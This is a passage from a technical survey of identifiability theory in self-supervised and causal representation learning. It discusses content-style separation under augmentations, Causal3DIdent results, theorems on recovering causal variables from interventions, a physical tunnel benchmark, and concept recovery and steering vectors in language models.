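| Also dependence within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Also dependence of style on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The 0.80 in the last row is consistent with a successful separation of content from style. The average style there was a linear function of the content, so even a perfect code for the content would predict much of the style.

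That explanation does not work for the 0.37, because content and style were still independent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that correlated content needs less capacity. Three coordinates were nearly enough to predict it, so the encoder used the spare capacity for style. They still conclude that the encoder block-identified the content in every setting. This seems too generous by their own definition, which requires the code to contain nothing but content. The theorem rules out such leakage at the optimum, so the trained encoder had presumably not reached it.

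They also varied the size of the code. With fewer than five coordinates, the encoder learned a mixture of the content factors and lost some information. With more than five, it also encoded style, which raises the entropy. Users must therefore give the method the number of content factors, which they do not know for ordinary photographs.

### Causal3DIdent

For a more realistic test, the researchers built Causal3DIdent, a data set of rendered scenes. Each scene shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon, under a coloured spotlight. Ten continuous factors describe the object's position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. Some factors depend on others. For example, hares tend to have a colour between those of the background and the spotlight, as camouflage.

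They trained a SimCLR-style encoder with eight outputs under different augmentations. Large crops kept at least 80% of the image, and small crops at least 8%. The published table labels all its scores as R², but according to the appendix, the score for class is the accuracy of a logistic regression. Guessing among seven classes would give 0.14. The other columns here are R².

| Augmentation | Class | Object rotation | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
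|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

None of these edits changes an object's class, so class is content in every row, and the theory predicts that it can always be recovered from the code. With small crops alone, it could not be recovered at all. This is probably because cropping preserves background hue, which is enough to tell most images apart, so the encoder can do well without learning shapes. Colour distortion removes this shortcut, which helps to explain why SimCLR needs both cropping and colour distortion to classify photographs well.

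The researchers also made views by changing the latent factors themselves and taking the matching rendered images from the data set. Class accuracy was then 1.00 whichever factors they changed, so the problem seems to come from editing pixels. Colour distortion produces combinations of colours that the renderer never would, and some features of these images may stay the same across both edits and be encoded instead of class. Rotating an image also moves the object, which changes several factors together and may violate the third assumption of the theorem.

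Von Kügelgen and colleagues' scores suggest that much more than class survives the combination of crops and colour distortion, although they conclude that it isolates class as the only content. Spotlight position is independent of class, yet the code predicted it with an R² of 0.93 after small crops and colour distortion. Object rotation does depend on class, but its score was 0.74 after large crops and colour distortion, compared with only 0.28 when the researchers varied rotation directly.

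The encoder also lost content it should have kept. When only hues changed, the R² for predicting one coordinate of the object's position was 0.15 from the final code but 0.88 from the layer before it. The researchers think the encoder could tell the limited number of comparison images apart without this coordinate. Using the earlier layer only partly solved the problem for class, where the score rose from 0.42 to 0.71 with colour distortion and from 0.28 to 0.43 with large crops. Results with Barlow Twins in place of SimCLR were broadly similar.

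### Who decides what counts as content

Content is whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, so the person who chooses them decides which information the encoder should discard. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in medical imaging. Suppose a clinic trains an encoder on photographs of skin lesions, with colour distortion as an augmentation, and suppose dark lesions are malignant and pale ones benign. Colour is then style, and the ideal encoder gives the same code to a dark and a pale lesion of the same shape. A classifier given only the code cannot distinguish the two, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

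A correlation between content and style could hide the loss of colour information. If 90% of irregular lesions are dark and 90% of round ones are pale, a classifier that uses shape to identify dark lesions will be right nine times out of ten, but it will miss every round, dark lesion. Keeping colour also has a drawback, because colour varies with the lighting and the camera. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that it is best to rely on content alone if style can change arbitrarily after training.

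Augmentation gives the user some control over what stays the same across views. The survey *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) contrasts this with data where the views are given, such as the sound and pictures of a video. Researchers then have to defend, case by case, the hypothesis that the views share the right factors.

Better control over the augmentations might even separate the content factors from one another. In *Variance Fingerprints*, Smith (2026) lets content factors fluctuate between views around a fixed average for each image. The strength of each augmentation differs from image to image, and the learner is given these strengths. It can tell factors apart when their variation depends differently on the strengths. The method recovered the factors almost perfectly on synthetic data. On simple images of flat shapes, augmentations targeting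 known factors improved the match between learned coordinates and factors. The results on Causal3DIdent suggest that such targeted augmentations may be harder to design for photographs.

### Invariance without causation

The proof of Theorem 4.4 depends on something staying the same across views. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), Yao, Rancati, Francesco Locatello and colleagues at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria argue that this idea underlies much of the field. In their framework, what stays the same may be the exact value of some factors (as with augmentation), their distribution (as when an intervention affects only other variables), or the way they depend on the previous moment in a time series.

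The main theorem of Yao and colleagues covers several invariances at once. Each invariance concerns a group of factors. The learner must know which observations share the invariance and how many factors the group contains, although some methods don't need the number. The invariance must also fail if any other factor is mixed into the group. Under these conditions, an encoder block-identifies every group if it keeps all the information about the group and respects the invariance. If each group contains a single factor, the encoder fully disentangles them. Yao and colleagues derive 30 published results as special cases, although they say that one line of work on interventions does not fit directly.

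Factors outside all the groups, such as style, are not identifiable in general. Yao and colleagues show that an encoder that preserves all the information can recover these factors if they are independent of the invariant ones. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) does not require this independence. It instead uses data from several domains whose styles differ enough, and assumes conditions on how the factors affect the image.

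To separate invariance from causation, Yao and colleagues simulated a causal chain of three variables. They gave the middle variable a new distribution, but the third kept responding to its old values. This "nintervention" makes no sense as an intervention, because it cuts the middle variable off from its effects as well as its causes. But it leaves the distributions of the first and third variables unchanged, and they report that existing interventional methods need only this invariance to identify variables. Recovering the causal graph still requires causal assumptions.

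Yao and colleagues also applied the principle to videos of ants, recorded to test whether exposure to a chemical changes how much the ants groom each other. A classifier labels each frame as grooming or not, and its mistakes can bias the estimated effect. They added a penalty for making larger errors on some videos than on others. When annotations covered only a minority of the videos, a penalty of the right strength cut the average bias from 100% of the true effect to 20%, but too strong a penalty made the classifier less accurate. This is good evidence that invariance is useful in training, but weaker evidence about identifiability, because the classifier learned from labels and the test did not compare its representation with the true latent factors.

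### Theory and practice

In a position paper, *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) list gaps between such theorems and working systems, some of which appear in the results above. Theorists describe augmentation as a change in latent factors, but practitioners edit pixels. Theorists also assume infinite data and perfect training. They have no settled explanation of why an earlier layer often gives a better representation than the last one, or why encoders sometimes learn factors that no theorem guarantees.

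They also criticise practitioners for judging an encoder mostly by how well it classifies photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Recording an object's orientation does not improve an encoder's score on this test if the class does not depend on orientation. On Causal3DIdent, for instance, the two combinations of crops and colour distortion differed by only 0.03 in class accuracy, but by 0.34 in the R² for spotlight position. Reizinger and colleagues suggest building synthetic data sets as large as ImageNet with known latent factors, so that researchers can check what an encoder has recovered.

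In experiments they cite, the choice of augmentations affected classification accuracy more than the choice of self-supervised method. This fits the theory, since the augmentations determine the content. But they also cite work suggesting that people can design good augmentations without prior knowledge of the data, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that a user must decide in advance what to preserve. As a remedy, they propose "Singular Identifiability Theory", which would cover the whole training process, including the network's starting weights and the path of optimisation. So far it is a research programme without theorems of its own.

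## Recovering causal variables from interventions

A representation can separate an object's position from its colour without showing whether moving the object to another shelf would change its colour. In the factory that paints objects according to their shelf, that depends on the causal graph. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most work on causality assumes someone has already chosen and measured the causal variables. They made recovering these variables and the relations between them a research programme.

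*From statistical to causal learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the need for causal knowledge with two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it. Knocking out gene A therefore weakens the trait, but knocking out gene B has no effect on it. A model that has learned only the correlations cannot predict which knockout will change the trait.

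Independence is also too strict a requirement, since separate things such as forks and knives often appear together. Schölkopf and colleagues instead propose to factorise the distribution of the variables into causal mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes:

p(v₁, …, v_n) = ∏ᵢ p(vᵢ | causes of vᵢ).

Independent factors are the special case in which no variable causes another. The programme also relies on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a change in the world usually alters only a few mechanisms. If a finger supporting a cube moves and the cube falls, many pixels change, but only one mechanism does. A model with the right variables should therefore need few adjustments in a new setting.

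### Why the noise terms fit equally well

A structural causal model computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the factory, suppose position is v₁ = u₁ and colour is v₂ = v₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The term u₂ measures how far an object's paint differs from the usual colour for its shelf.

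Another model can use u₁ and u₂ themselves as its latent factors, with no arrow between them, and generate exactly the same images by moving the two equations into the mixing function. This ambiguity is in addition to the one in the 2019 theorem, which already shows that a learner cannot identify u₁ and u₂.

Repainting the objects at random distinguishes the two models. In the causal model, only the mechanism for colour changes. In the rival model, the departure from the shelf's usual colour, u₂ = v₂ − v₁, now depends on position, because an object's colour no longer depends on its shelf. A perfect intervention on u₂ would make it independent of u₁, so no perfect intervention on a single factor of the rival model could produce the new images.

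### The theorems of 2023

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, turned this idea into two theorems. The learner receives several data sets, called environments, which share one mixing function and one causal model. Each intervention changes the mechanism of a single variable, and the learner doesn't know which one. The causal mechanisms and the mixing function can take almost any smooth form, but the mixing must be invertible and free of noise, and the learner must know the number of variables. The theorems also assume faithfulness, which means the variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies.

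For two variables, their theorem requires:

- an observational data set, which the learner knows to be free of interventions;
- one perfect intervention on each variable;
- densities that are smooth and positive everywhere;
- for each intervention, a ratio of new to old mechanism that strictly rises or strictly falls with the variable, whatever the values of its causes;
- a "genericity" condition, which excludes interventions finely tuned to the original mechanisms.

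The learner can then recover both variables, each up to a smooth invertible rescaling, and the graph.

The key step compares the density of the same image in two data sets. Suppose an intervention shifts the mean of position from 0 to 1. Each density is a product of three terms: the density of position, the density of colour given position, and a factor for how much the mixing function stretches or compresses space. The intervention changes only the first, so the others cancel in the ratio:

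exp(−(v₁ − 1)²/2) / exp(−v₁²/2) = exp(v₁ − 1/2).

If an image's probability density is about 1.65 times as high in the shifted data as in the unshifted data, then v₁ = 1; if it is 0.61 times as high, then v₁ = 0. A classifier trained on equal numbers of images from both data sets can estimate this ratio, which equals the odds that an image came from the shifted set. The learner is not given the size of the shift, so it can recover position only on an unknown scale.

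Recovering colour takes another step, because the ratio for repainting depends on both position and colour. In the repainted data, the true colour is independent of position, and the learner's second coordinate must be independent of its first. So at every position, the map from the second coordinate to the true colour must turn one fixed distribution into another. Only two smooth invertible maps in one dimension can do this, one increasing and one decreasing, and the map cannot jump between them as position changes. It is therefore the same at every position, and the second coordinate depends only on colour.

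So far, we have assumed that the learner matches each intervention to the right variable. If it swaps them, it must treat the repainting as an intervention on its first variable and the shift in position as an intervention on its second. The ratio for repainting must then depend on the first variable alone, and the shift leaves the distribution of that variable unchanged. The ratio would therefore have the same distribution before and after the shift, which the genericity condition rules out. For example, if the factory repaints with a mean colour m and variance 1, the condition fails only when m is exactly 1/2.

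A model fails the requirement on the ratios even if it violates it at only one value of the cause. For objects at position m, the usual paint already has mean m and variance 1, so repainting does not change their distribution of colours, and the ratio is constant instead of rising or falling. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used linear Gaussian models of this kind in their experiments, so the theorem does not strictly cover those experiments.

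### Imperfect interventions, and more variables

An imperfect intervention changes a variable's mechanism without cutting the variable off from its causes. Suppose the factory still paints by shelf but shifts every colour by 1, so that v₂ = v₁ + u₂ + 1. The density ratio is now exp(u₂ − 1/2), which identifies the noise term instead of the colour. Under the rival model, an intervention on u₂ produces the same data. The argument about the second coordinate also fails, because the distribution of colour still varies with position, so the map may also vary with position.

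To recover any number of causal variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two different perfect interventions on each. The learner must know which two data sets come from interventions on the same variable, but not which variable that is, and it needs no observational data. Both interventions remove the variable's dependence on its causes, so the ratio of the two densities depends on that variable alone. This holds for every variable, including those that are effects of others. The learner finds the arrows of the causal graph by checking which variables still depend on one another after an intervention.

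Pairing also avoids a combinatorial problem, since there are n! − 1 ways to match n single interventions to the wrong variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one intervention per variable is enough in general, given suitable conditions against fine-tuning. But pairing assumes more knowledge than the phrase "unknown interventions" suggests. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the variables. Such knowledge is still realistic in some laboratories, for instance when researchers run the same experiment at two settings.

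The order and scale of the variables remain ambiguous, and further interventions of this kind cannot resolve the ambiguity. Every intervention in the true model has an equivalent in a rescaled model that affects the same number of variables. A learner therefore cannot predict that an action will move an object by ten centimetres.

The learner can still measure how strongly one variable influences another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues remove the arrow from cause to effect, replace the cause with an independent copy as the effect's input, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the new one. They prove that this divergence is the same for all equivalent representations. For v₂ = v₁ + u₂, it is ½ log 2, or about 0.35, whatever scales the learner uses for position and colour.

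Their experiments tested the two-variable theorem on simulated data, with 200,000 points in each of three environments. For each of 20 data-generating processes, they trained four kinds of model, one for each combination of right or wrong graph and right or swapped intervention targets. Only models with the right graph and targets had mean correlation coefficients close to 1. These models also fitted the data best in most cases, so a learner could usually choose the graph and targets by comparing likelihoods. The observations had only two dimensions, far fewer than images have.

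### Fewer demands on the environments

Researchers often cannot intervene, but they may have data from different places or times. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes such data as exchangeable. The order of the observations within an environment does not matter, but the parameters behind them vary between environments. In this framework, an intervention is one way of changing a parameter.

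The main theorem of Reizinger and colleagues concerns two observed variables. Earlier work had shown how to find the direction of causation when both the distribution of the cause and the mechanism for the effect vary. They prove that variation in either one is enough. For example, if several factories arrange their shelves differently but paint by the same rule, the distribution of positions changes but the distribution of colour given position does not. In a model that runs from colour to position, both the distribution of colours and the distribution of position given colour would normally change.

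For latent variables, Reizinger and colleagues show that several existing theorems already depend on such variation. They combine two of these theorems to recover the causal variables, the noise terms and the graph from n + 1 interventions, whereas using the theorems separately would take 2n + 1. The combined result requires noise from a restricted family of distributions and builds on a theorem by Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis about imperfect interventions. Reizinger and colleagues describe that theorem as recovering each variable up to rescaling, but Ng and colleagues describe it as leaving some variables mixed with their causes. Ng and colleagues' description fits the example of the shifted paints.

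Ng and colleagues allow imperfect interventions on several variables at once, without knowing the targets or which environments share them. They assume that each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, or a similar model in which the causes also affect the size of the noise. They also require the mechanisms to vary enough across environments.

The Gaussian noise helps determine the direction of the arrows. If a variable has no effects, it enters the logarithm of the joint density only through the term −(vᵢ − f(causes))²/2σ². The second derivative of this term with respect to vᵢ is constant, so all third derivatives that differentiate twice by vᵢ are zero. A variable with effects also appears in the equations for those effects, which are generally nonlinear, so those third derivatives are generally not all zero. The method finds a variable without effects, identifies its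 causes, removes it and repeats.

This recovers the whole graph, but a variable may stay mixed with a direct cause if that cause also directly causes all of the variable's own effects. In a chain v₁ → v₂ → v₃, the first two variables are recovered unmixed. The third has no effects, so the condition holds trivially and it may stay mixed with v₂. In simulations of such a chain, the estimates closely matched the first two variables but matched the third less closely. In the factory example, the learner might likewise recover u₂ instead of colour.

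Environments can be expensive to collect, and all these theorems assume unlimited data from each. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) addresses both problems for models with linear causal mechanisms and linear mixing. The interventions hold several variables constant at once, much as a gene knock-out sets a gene's activity to zero. The observations in an environment then span only the directions of the variables that still vary. Intersecting the spaces from all environments in which a given variable still varies isolates that variable's direction. This works if, for any two variables, some environment holds the first constant but not the second, and another does the reverse.

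The number of environments therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables. For example, six environments can form 20 different sets of three, so each of 20 variables can have its own set in which it is held constant. The learner also needs observational data at two noise levels to find the graph. The table compares the requirements for a chain of 20 variables.

| Result | Mixing function | Interventions | Data required |
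|---|---|---|---|
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear | Perfect, one variable each, in known pairs | 40 data sets |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear | Perfect or imperfect, any number of variables | At least 116 data sets |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Hold several variables constant | 6 interventional environments, plus observational data at two noise levels |

Lee and colleagues also bound the errors from limited samples. The error in the estimated mixing function shrinks with the square root of the sample size, apart from logarithmic terms, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The learner recovers the exact graph with high probability if the weakest causal effect is large enough for the sample size. Comparable guarantees for nonlinear mixing would be more useful for images.

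### A test on a physical system

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three published methods on a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several sensors. The five latent factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. The researchers set these factors themselves, so they knew the true values. An ordinary supervised network could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

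They chose factor values to suit each method's causal assumptions, so the test mainly concerned the mixing function. They also ran each method on images and measurements from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. To guard against their own errors, they first replicated the settings of the original synthetic experiments and consulted the original researchers where necessary.

The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, comes from Simon Buchholz, Schölkopf and colleagues. It assumes a linear Gaussian causal model, a nonlinear mixing function and an intervention on each variable. The second, CITRIS, learns from sequences labelled with the factor that was intervened on at each step. In the table, graph errors are the number of changes needed to correct the estimated graph.

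| Method and measure | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation coefficient | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive: graph errors | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching factor | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a non-matching factor | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulator but failed on the real tunnel. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise in the light source and sensors, which violates the assumption of a deterministic mixing function. The 2023 theorems also rely on this assumption. With noise, several values of the cause may be compatible with one image, and the density ratio in the worked example becomes an average of exp(v₁ − 1/2) over those values. If the noise is small, this average is still close to the exact answer, so some methods may still work.

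CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so noise cannot be the main reason. Gamella and colleagues suspect that one of its components failed and caused the rest to fail, but they did not find the cause. They also left out a model selection method that the original researchers had used, because it requires access to the true factors.

The third method, by Dingling Yao and colleagues, looks for factors shared between different views, in this case images and sensor readings. It recovered the colours of the light but not the polariser angles, even though two of the views measured those angles almost directly. The encoders for the angle sensors worked, but the image encoder did not recover the angles. A supervised network with the same architecture could recover them, so the training objective or the optimisation is a more likely cause than the network's capacity. Results on the simulator were similar.

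After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, Gamella and colleagues published a correction to a statement about the R² score used for the multiview method, and clarified that different settings of the tunnel produce different images, as the theorems require. They still conclude that all three methods failed to recover the factors consistently. This shows that satisfying most of the theorems' assumptions is not enough to make these methods work, but it does not refute the theorems, which assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

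### Language models and chosen concepts

Interventions on latent variables are rarely available for language models. Nobody randomly assigned the beliefs and intentions of the people who wrote the training text, and researchers cannot change just one of these and have a web page written again. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), Goutham Rajendran, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore aim to recover only chosen concepts and leave the other latent factors undetermined.

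They represent a concept as one or more directions in the latent space. Instead of interventions, they use data sets selected for a concept, such as sentences with a positive sentiment. In their model, selection multiplies the original density by a factor that depends only on the concept. The mixing function cancels from the density ratio, as in the worked example, so the ratio depends on that concept alone. The number of data sets they need depends on the number of concepts, which may be much smaller than the number of latent factors.

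However, selection does not reveal causes. Selecting only red objects in the factory also favours the shelf whose objects are usually red, whereas painting objects red at random does not. A learner could therefore recover the concepts of colour and position without knowing whether position affects colour.

A similar ambiguity affects steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's internal activations to change its output. If the later layers ignore some direction, adding any amount of that direction to a steering vector doesn't change the vector's effect on the output, so many different vectors produce the same output. A steering vector may also combine two properties that occur together in the examples used to compute it. If the truthful answers are longer than the false ones, for example, the average difference between their activations may reflect both truthfulness and length.
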